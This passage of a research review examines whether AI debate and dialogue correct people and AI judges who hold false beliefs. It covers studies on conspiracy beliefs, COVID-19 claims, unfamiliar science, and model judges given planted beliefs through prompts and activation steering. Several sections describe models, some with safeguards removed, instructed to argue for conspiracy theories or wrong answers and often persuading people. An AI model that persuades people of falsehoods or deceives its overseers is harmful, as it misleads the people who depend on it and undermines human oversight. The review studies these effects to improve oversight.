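Belief in conspiracy theories is a harder case, because believers often distrust the sources that contradict them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants then discussed it over three rounds with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut that evidence, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. According to Scimex's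 press summary, *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, compared with 2,190 in the original summary, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, known for his work on the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments.

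The surest believers don't, on the whole, seem to revise their beliefs less than others do, which is the most important point for a judge with a confident false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found the effect even among people with "deeply entrenched beliefs", although they use the phrase more loosely than belief revision theorists do. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran similar dialogues with 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election, and belief in fraud fell most among the strongest deniers. That may be partly because high scores have further to fall.

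Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested for the same pattern against a control group. They ran dialogues with 472 people in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and with 1,042 people in the days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After the Kirk assassination, each additional 10 points of initial belief was associated with a further drop of about 1.5 points. After the attempt on Trump, initial belief made no detectable difference to the size of the drop.

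Even so, an average reduction of 20% would leave most confident believers still believing the conspiracy. Someone who starts at 95 would end at 76 and still vote for it. If the ratings were probabilities, a fall from 95% to 76% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 6 against the conspiracy, about a third of the 19 needed to bring this person to 50%.

#### What does the work

*Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 study, had 1,297 people talk to GPT-4 under eight versions of the procedure. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI meant to change their minds, when the AI offered information without trying to persuade, when it was brief, and when the participants' task was to debate it. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without giving any counterevidence. People who reported being persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach,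 and people who scored higher on open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more.

Some participants knew the AI's aim and still revised their beliefs. This is encouraging because they evidently didn't dismiss its evidence as something it would have said regardless. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the dialogues also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, so the result doesn't seem to depend on special trust in AI.

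Other dialogues have worked with much less evidence. Almost nothing was publicly known about the Trump gunman when Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran their first experiment, so the model relied more on asking open questions and pointing out how little anyone knew yet. Belief still fell by about 7 points relative to the control group and by nearly 6 points relative to people who only read a list of the known facts, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of the facts alone. Similarly, the chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* weakened people's conviction by prompting them to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theories.

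It is unclear whether these gains spread to new questions. Two months after the Trump dialogues, participants had about half the control group's odds of saying that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk dialogues, Costello, Rabb and colleagues checked beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church and found no significant difference.

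### When the AI argues for the false side

In all of these dialogues the AI argued for the truth, or at least for the better-supported view. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four studies each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

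| Model | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither side had a consistent advantage. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

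Large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, which the averages do not show. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found the same asymmetry with the newer models. Promoting a theory tended to convince many people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led fewer people to abandon it more completely. Overturning a confident belief takes a large shift, so this difference may be the most hopeful result in the study.

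The participants' ratings are less encouraging. In the first two studies, people thought the AI that promoted the conspiracy had better arguments and was more informative and less adversarial, even though about a quarter of its claims were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that this is because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model was challenging their judgment. This is belief bias again, and it would presumably be worse in people who started at 95 on the scale than in these participants, who started near 55.

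Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the promoting effect by about two-thirds and left debunking as strong as before. The promoting effect fell partly because, in about 15% of promoting conversations with this instruction, the model didn't really argue for the theory. When it did, it still raised belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations in the first three studies raised belief by 5 to 12 points. So verified quotations, which Khan and colleagues used to keep debaters honest, would stop a debater from inventing evidence but not from misleading the judge with real evidence.

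### From a dialogue to a debate

The model had no opponent in these dialogues, whose success people often cite first when they argue that AI could correct a mistaken judge. A second, equally capable model defending the conspiracy theory could have answered each point as it came up, and the earlier table of odds shows how much such replies can weaken a good case. The "debate the AI" condition in *Just the facts* comes closest to such a contest, since believers there had to defend their own view, but an ordinary person is a much weaker opponent than a second GPT-4.

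Costello, Pelrine and colleagues let people hear both sides, one after the other. After GPT-4o without safeguards had talked participants into a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. But the researchers had also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and that AI had no chance to reply. The correction was therefore closer to the trusted feedback in the memory experiments than to anything a debater can offer.

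The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the study measures how far a false case can move an undecided person, not how well an AI could defend a falsehood that someone already holds. Defending an existing belief ought to be easier, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues list entrenching believers among the topics for future research. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, so raising a judge's trust in all debaters would also help the dishonest one.

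In the 2024 study, believers explained their reasons before the model responded, and the follow-up suggests that much of the dialogues' effect comes from addressing those reasons. In the 2018 debate protocol, the judge says nothing until the verdict, so an honest debater has to guess which reason for the false belief to attack, while the opponent can just agree with the judge.

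## Experiments with people who start out wrong

Three recent studies asked human judges for an answer, showed them arguments on both sides, and then asked again. Two of them include enough detail to calculate correction and harm rates. The third examined judges who knew which answer the AI favoured.

### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges with strong prior beliefs, so they chose COVID-19 as the subject. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68, half with mainstream views and half sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

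In each session, the judge read a claim, said whether it was true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then either watched two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debate the claim for three rounds, or discussed it with a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Afterwards they answered again. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

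The judge could question either debater after each round, which gave the honest debater a chance to find out why the judge was wrong. The 2018 protocol doesn't offer this. But Rahman and colleagues also gave the models a pool of web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false answer, and judges had to rely on what the models told them about these pages.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate also made judges' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy, while consultancy made it a worse one. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence in the wrong answer rose about twice as much with consultancy as with debate.

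#### Sceptics and wrong answers

Judges with a sceptical outlook were not necessarily wrong about individual claims. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly, compared with 64.2% for mainstream judges. Many of the claims have little to do with what divides the two groups. For example, somebody who thinks all masks are useless could easily accept that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Neither outlook gives much reason to believe or doubt another claim, that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

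Rahman and colleagues write in their abstract that debate helped sceptics who had initially misjudged claims, by 4.7 percentage points. That figure is the gap between sceptics' final accuracy after debate (69.0%) and after consultancy (64.3%). It includes sceptics who were right from the start, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). Among sceptics who began with the wrong answer, the published percentages imply that debate corrected 46% and consultancy 49%. For mainstream judges, the rates were 43% and 42%. So wrong sceptics were about as likely to change their answers as wrong mainstream judges, and debate was no better than consultancy at correcting either group.

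The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change.

#### Results by confidence

Initial confidence made more difference. Rahman and colleagues grouped the sessions by the judge's starting confidence: low (0–40), moderate (40–70) or strong (70–100). They published the rates as percentages, and the counts below are reconstructed to fit those percentages and the overall totals.

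| Initial confidence | Debate: wrong judges corrected | Debate: right judges misled | Consultancy: wrong judges corrected | Consultancy: right judges misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
| Moderate | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 33 of 71 (46.5%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) |
| Strong | 23 of 69 (33.3%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 31 of 74 (41.9%) | 43 of 161 (26.7%) |
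| All | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 43 of 283 (15.2%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) | 85 of 275 (30.9%) |

Debate corrected wrong judges less often the more confident they were. Among the most confident, consultancy corrected more judges than debate did, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Compared with debate, consultancy also misled twice as many of the confident judges who had been right.

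Among sessions that began with strong confidence, debate changed the judge's answer from wrong to right in 23 and from right to wrong in 21, so accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.7%. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 76.7% where initial confidence was low and from 56.0% to 66.7% where it was moderate. Debate produced a net gain of 31 correct answers overall, 29 of them from judges who began with low or moderate confidence.

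Confident judges who started out wrong were about two and a half times as likely to switch as those who started out right, so confident judges didn't ignore the truth. But more than two-thirds of them started out right, and the small share of that larger group who switched to the wrong answer cancelled the gains from those who switched to the right one.

The strong group also covers a wide range of confidence. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, a judge at 70 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 2 to change their verdict, while a judge at 95 needs a ratio of 19. The third of wrong judges whom debate corrected may mostly have started near 70. The results don't separate judges near 70 from those near 95, so they don't show what debate does for someone who is almost certain.

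#### What a lone adviser can do

In consultancy, where one adviser argues unopposed, judges changed their minds more often when the adviser was right. When the judge started out wrong and the adviser was right, the judge switched to the right answer in 62 of 83 sessions (74.7%). When the judge started out right and the adviser was wrong, the judge gave up the right answer in 71 of 140 sessions (50.7%). Mainstream judges did so more often, in 46 of 76 such sessions.

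Other experiments have found a weaker advantage for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when persuaders could only give bare hints, participants were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as from a false claim to a true one. True claims did better when participants could talk with the persuader. In one of the experiments, which compared human persuaders with language models, this advantage was significant only for the humans.

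Debate corrected 44.8% of wrong judges, about 30 percentage points fewer than an honest adviser did without an opponent defending the judge's mistake. But in consultancy, where judges have a single adviser, they had no way of knowing whether that adviser was honest. When the adviser defended the judge's mistake, only 18.9% of wrong judges changed their answer, perhaps because they reconsidered by themselves or found the case for their own view weaker than they expected. Each kind of adviser appeared about half the time, so consultancy's overall correction rate was nearly the same as debate's.

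#### Who the debate judges were

Rahman and colleagues didn't assign judges to debate and consultancy at random, which seriously weakens the comparison between the two. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group and had already practised the task.

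Careful judges are presumably harder to mislead, so the low harm rate under debate may be partly due to the judges instead of the protocol. Selecting careful judges is less of a problem for the before-and-after comparison within debate, though less careful judges might have gained less. The 448 sessions also came from only 51 people, who each judged about nine debates, so they provide less evidence than 448 independent sessions would.

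### Judges facing unfamiliar science

In the study by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only once, which removes the effect of practice. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things).

Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a more specific question on the same topic and rated their confidence. One such question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only funded research that came to nothing. Next they read a debate on that question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three turns of up to 100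 words each, and answered the question again. The judges couldn't question the debaters, who didn't know what the judge believed. In the consultancy condition, judges could question the single adviser.

Carro and colleagues report reversals as a share of all judges. In the debate group, 20.65% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4.35% switched from right to wrong. Dividing the first figure by the share of judges who started out wrong gives the correction rate, and dividing the second by the share who started out right gives the harm rate.

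| Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, 47 with a true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Debate, 45 with a false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Consultancy, all 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

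The overall gain under debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy produced no gain, but it raised the judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68.

Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a false general belief. Accuracy rose more in this group than in the other because 80% of its members started with the wrong answer, so there were more people to correct. Debate corrected nearly the same share of wrong judges in both groups, 36% in this one and 33% in the other, so the larger gain is not evidence that debate works best on people who are mistaken about the subject as a whole.

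The gain in this group isn't significant either after Carro and colleagues adjust for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.163), and they call the pattern descriptive. After reading the debate, 25 of the 45 still had the wrong answer, slightly more than would be expected if they had picked at random.

#### How firm these beliefs were

Few of these judges can have held a confident false belief. Carro and colleagues wanted to test whether debate works when prior beliefs are weak, so they chose topics on which people were unlikely to have strong views. The judges' average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, and 61 among those with a false general belief.

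Someone who has never thought about supersonic passenger jets might wrongly guess that they don't exist. They probably have no other beliefs that depend on this guess, so the first paragraph they read about Concorde may be enough to change their mind. Their mistake is close to a knowledge gap. In discussing why their AI judges benefited less than the humans, Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

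They also checked whether less confident judges gained more from debate. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points more among the less confident half, and other cutoffs gave similar results, but none of the differences was significant. The differences were in the same direction as in Rahman and colleagues' results.

#### Would the judges have improved anyway?

No group in the study answered the question twice without a debate or consultancy in between. People who are guessing may change their answer the second time anyway. The omission matters more here because the debate group happened to start at 41.3% accuracy, below chance, while the consultancy group started at 51.3%. A group that starts with unlucky guesses will tend to drift back up towards 50%.

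Drift probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Of the 92 judges, 23 switched answers, and 19 of those switches were corrections. If wrong and right judges had been equally likely to switch, about 13 or 14 of the 23 would have been corrections, and a result at least as favourable as 19 would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Still, the true effect is likely to be smaller than 16 percentage points.

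In the same study, another 232 people read a debate and answered again on their own before joining a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.1%, a gain of about 8 points, half that of the main group. Debate corrected 39 of the 113 who started out wrong (35%), the same rate as in the main group. It also misled 21 of the 119 who started out right (18%), somewhat more than in the main group.

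In total, 324 people each judged one debate alone. Debate corrected 58 of them and misled 25. A correction rate of about one in three seems fairly reliable for questions of this kind. The harm rate is less certain, because it was 11% in two of the three groups and 26% in the third.

Another limitation is that Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, and had no outside experts check them.

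#### Whether the correction spreads

If debate had changed what judges believed about the topic as a whole, it should also have helped them answer other questions on it. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 more people. For example, a judge might read the debate about American policy in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a failed test flight. A judge who now accepts that there was a market for supersonic travel to restrict should also accept that the aircraft existed, and so find the commercial flight more plausible.

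Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because 58.4% is almost identical to the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the question they had read about. But 58.4% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. The difference between the two debate groups could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

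This leaves open how the successful judges changed their minds. Some may have revised their picture of the subject, while others may have accepted one fact they had just heard in the debate without noticing that it contradicted something else they believed. Either would count as a correct verdict, and the difference wouldn't matter for training the debaters on that one question. It would matter for the next debate, because a judge who had kept the false general belief would start that debate still holding it.

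### Judges who know which answer the AI favours

A judge may also be biased by a belief about the AI itself. If a system is right most of the time and the judge knows which answer it prefers, the judge has good reason to favour that answer. When the system is wrong, favouring its answer gives the judge a false belief.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*. In their preliminary experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model that they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then gave their probabilities again. Before the conversation, half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, similar to a one-round debate. When asked directly,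 the model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

Participants who saw the two opposing arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The difference wasn't significant, so the arguments produced no clear overall benefit. The model itself was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than participants who hadn't seen the arguments.

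Seeing the arguments made participants defer less to the model. In the extended version of the study, Recchia and colleagues measure how far each participant's odds moved towards the model's answer. On average, the move was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 5 for participants who hadn't seen the arguments and about 3 for those who had. For comparison, if a model is right on 75% of two-answer questions, its answer alone justifies a ratio of 3.

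On the questions that the model got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't (p < 0.001). This result bears most directly on correcting a judge, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. The group that saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the model was usually right and distrusting it was usually a mistake.

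Across both groups, 72 of the 192 participants gave the right answer to the question that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand, but it supported the right answer in the conversation and didn't openly contradict itself later. In 40 others, the participant noticed that the model was contradicting itself, or pieced together the answer by asking in several different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that searching for contradictions would do little against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive. An opposing debater might help in those cases by pointing out errors that don't show up as contradictions.

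#### Research that confirmed the mistake

The study's title comes from a finding in its main experiment, which didn't include opposing arguments. In that experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. Half also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check it.

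After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. Many had looked for something that specifically contradicted the AI, found nothing, and taken that as support. But failing to find a mistake was only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the topics were specialised and experts judged that only about 40% of the AI-written research questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

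The research questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. That group is too small for a firm conclusion, but its result is no evidence that seeing the AI's answer first helped.

These participants didn't start out confidently wrong. In the preliminary experiment, their first answers were right 55% of the time, and many were close to pure guesses. The AI supplied the false belief, and the participants' checking then strengthened it. The worry for debate is that a judge may know or guess, before the debate begins, what the system would say. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and recommend that future experiments show judges the system's answer first, to test whether a protocol still works.

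The study doesn't show that debate would fail this test. Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tried and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Those protocols used one static argument on each side, followed by a conversation with a weaker model, rather than several rounds in which debaters answer each other. The preliminary experiment does suggest that showing a judge the other side can weaken their attachment to the AI's mistakes, even where it doesn't raise overall accuracy.

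### Protecting right answers and correcting wrong ones

Debate did better than consultancy in both studies that compared them. It might have done so by correcting more judges who were wrong or by misleading fewer who were right. The next table gives each effect as a share of all judges or sessions, so the two add up to the change in accuracy.

| Study and condition | Moved from wrong to right | Moved from right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
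|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 16.5% | 9.6% | +6.9 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 17.6% | 19.0% | −1.3 points |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 20.7% | 4.3% | +16.3 points |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% | −2.5 points |

In both studies, about the same share of people moved from wrong to right under debate as under consultancy. Essentially all of debate's advantage came from moving fewer people from right to wrong. For Carro and colleagues' judges, the change in accuracy was 18.8 points better under debate, and about 18 of those points came from misleading fewer people. For Rahman and colleagues' judges, it was 8.3 points better, because debate gained 9.4 points by misleading fewer people and lost about one by correcting slightly fewer.

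The two studies share few weaknesses, which makes this result more believable. Rahman and colleagues' debate judges were a selected group, and Carro and colleagues' judges started out unusually inaccurate. Neither flaw would obviously produce the same pattern in the other study.

Debate can protect a judge from a false argument because the opposing debater supplies objections. When a lone adviser argues for a falsehood, the judge has only their own knowledge to set against it. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which the models found in about two-thirds of debates and about half of consultancies.

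But how much debate protects judges, compared with a lone adviser, depends on how often that adviser is wrong. Both studies made the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave debate a lot to protect against. Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest that if their advisers had been right 70% of the time, judges' accuracy after consultancy would have been about 70%, the same as after debate. This rough estimate assumes that judges would have responded to right and wrong advice as they actually did. GPT-4 was right on 75% of Recchia and colleagues' questions. An adviser that chooses its own answer might therefore match debate on average, as long as its mistakes aren't concentrated on questions the judge also gets wrong. This condition matters most when the judge and the AI share a false belief, because the adviser will simply agree with the judge.

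The comparison with consultancy also doesn't show whether debate is better than leaving the judge alone. A judge who always kept their first answer would have a harm rate of zero. Debate improves on that first answer only if it corrects more judges than it misleads, which it did in both studies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, though, most of the benefit disappeared when judges were confident. Debate moved 10.0% of strongly confident judges from wrong to right and 9.2% from right to wrong, a net gain of less than one percentage point.

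Both studies support a correction rate of between a third and a half for ordinary wrong answers. When the judge was fairly sure, the rate was about a third, even after three rounds of argument in which the judge could question an honest debater directly.

People with more deeply held beliefs would probably be corrected less often. In the baseline condition of *Just the facts*, GPT-4 argued for the truth unopposed, yet only 16.5% of the conspiracy believers who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. The COVID-19 judges who started out wrong changed sides more than two and a half times as often, even with an opponent defending their mistake, so they can't have held their beliefs nearly as firmly. If adding an opponent reduces correction for conspiracy believers as it seems to have done for the COVID-19 judges, a debate would change the verdict of fewer than one in six of them.

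## Experiments with AI judges given false beliefs

People with firm false beliefs are hard to recruit, and an experimenter can't show the same person the same debate twice, once with the belief and once without it. Language models avoid both problems. A researcher can give a model a belief, have it judge a debate, then show the same debate to a fresh copy with the opposite belief. AI judges also matter in their own right, because Irving and colleagues expected a model to judge most debates, and Kenton and colleagues already used a model as the judge in their training runs.

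Another reason Carro and colleagues planted false beliefs was that there would otherwise have been few mistakes for debate to correct. Their topics are obscure to most people but probably well covered in models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, answered 85% of the questions correctly before reading any debate.

### Ways of planting a belief

Carro and colleagues gave judges false beliefs mainly through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. They told each judge that it had a certain general belief, for example that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and that it should respond "authentically from this perspective". The judge then answered one of the specific questions before and after reading a debate, as the human judges had. Each debate ran twice, once with the true answer first and once with it second.

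They tried two further methods on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. One added a demographic description to the prompt. The other, which they call persona capping, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They had the model answer 50 science-related questions in the role of a persona, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying who dismisses bold scientific announcements. They then compared its activations in that role with its usual ones to get a direction, *v*, that represents the persona. While the model judged, they measured how far its activations, *h*, pointed along *v*, which is *h·v*. If *h·v* was below a threshold τ, they added (τ − *h·v*)*v* to the activations, which raised it to τ.

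With capping alone, the judges' first answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% with the system prompt alone and 79% with all three methods together. Capping alone also reduced Gemma's accuracy below its ordinary level, even with personas meant to give it true beliefs.

### Debate and the larger models

The table shows results for five larger models whose system prompt contained a false belief. The counts are calculated from Carro and colleagues' published percentages.

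| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6 of 165 (4%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 42 of 163 (26%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 12 of 186 (6%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 40 of 191 (21%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

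Debate corrected 13% of the AI judges' wrong answers overall, compared with 36% for human judges with a false general belief in the same study. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 clearly got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved, but four in five of its answers were still wrong.

The last column shows a strange result. Most judges that had picked the right specific answer despite their false general belief gave it up after the debate. This is probably because Carro and colleagues made each debater argue from the general belief that went with its answer, so the debate showed which answer the judge's assigned belief supported. A judge with the false belief about supersonic aircraft might at first accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then change its answer after a debater points out that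 nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

Judges with true beliefs became more accurate after the same debates. GPT-5.2 with a true belief corrected 26 of its 27 wrong answers and kept all its right ones, ending at 99.5% accuracy. With a false belief, it ended at 5.6%. The sentence stating the belief in the system prompt therefore determined nearly every verdict.

The effect also extended to other questions on the same topic. After Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate on one question, its accuracy on another fell from 14.7% to 5.6% when it held a false belief and rose from 88.9% to 96.5% when it held a true one. A single adviser (consultancy) helped this judge more than a debate did. After consultancy, accuracy rose from 11% to 21% among judges with a false belief but fell 17 points among those with a true belief. Carro and colleagues think the judge simply deferred to whoever was talking to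 it.

The models' confidence poorly predicted which of them would change their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence in its first answers was 94 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's was 77, yet debate corrected 21% of Gemini's wrong answers and 4% of GPT-5.2's. If the confidence scores were real probabilities, GPT-5.2 should have been much easier to correct than Gemini.

### Small models and the order of the debaters

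Results for the small models look mixed at first. With the false belief in the system prompt, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 32.5% and Gemma's from 11.3% to 17.5%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 13.5%. But Llama and Gemma improved only when the debater with the true answer came first. In that order Llama reached 45.8% and Gemma 25.0%. These judges tended to favour the first speaker whatever the argument, so their gains are weak evidence that debate corrected anything. (Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias.)

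Qwen got worse in either order. When Carro and colleagues combined all three methods of planting the belief, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%, it never switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and its confidence rose from 93 to 98.

### Judges who make their own mistakes

Carro and colleagues also tested every judge without an assigned belief. Debate made the small models less accurate, though only Gemma's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. Among the larger models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed significance, and the other three barely changed.

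In these runs the models made their own errors, which are arguably closer to real false beliefs than those given in a prompt. The five larger models gave 115 wrong answers before the debates, and debate corrected 42 of them, or 37%. That is close to the rate for people in the same study, and nearly three times the rate for judges with a false belief in their prompt. But debate also turned 41 of the models' 865 right answers wrong, so the net gain was one answer in 980. Although debate reversed under 5% of the right answers, the models had so many to begin with that these losses nearly cancelled the corrections.

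The 37% is a rough figure. Each question counts twice, once for each order of the debaters, so the number of separate mistakes is only about half the number counted. It is also unclear how many of the mistakes were misconceptions rather than guesses.

### Why persona judges did better

Rahman and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from a similar idea. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics and other details, along with their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, or 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the persona. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the human judges scored 70.1%.

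The two studies measured different things. Rahman and colleagues' 78.5% is accuracy after the debate, averaged over mainstream and sceptical personas. It includes judges who were right all along, so it isn't a correction rate. Carro and colleagues' figures in the table cover only judges with a false belief, on questions written so that the false belief pointed to the wrong answer. Many of the COVID-19 claims, by contrast, had little to do with what divided sceptics from mainstream judges.

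The prompts also differed. Carro and colleagues told judges to answer from the assigned perspective. Rahman and colleagues described the persona, then asked the judge to keep "an analytical and objective tone" and to challenge claims made without evidence, which conflicts with imitating a stubborn person. Their persona prompt also told judges to count evidence as verified only if it came with a link. The plain GPT-4o prompt had no such rule, which may explain part of the gain over plain GPT-4o.

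Finally, Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite web pages, and accurate pages were much easier to find than misleading ones, so the honest side probably had better material. Carro and colleagues suggest that the studies differ in how strongly the planted beliefs overrode what the models already knew, which is consistent with these differences.

### Belief or obedience

The most serious objection to these experiments is that a model given a belief in its prompt may only be following instructions. Carro and colleagues' prompt makes this a real concern. Before the final verdict, it told the judge to decide only from its prior belief and the arguments, without relying on general knowledge, but also said the judge could revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that judges may find these instructions contradictory,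 and that some of the mixed results may come from how models trade one off against the other. If so, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may mostly reflect how strictly each model plays its assigned role, rather than how firmly it holds its beliefs.

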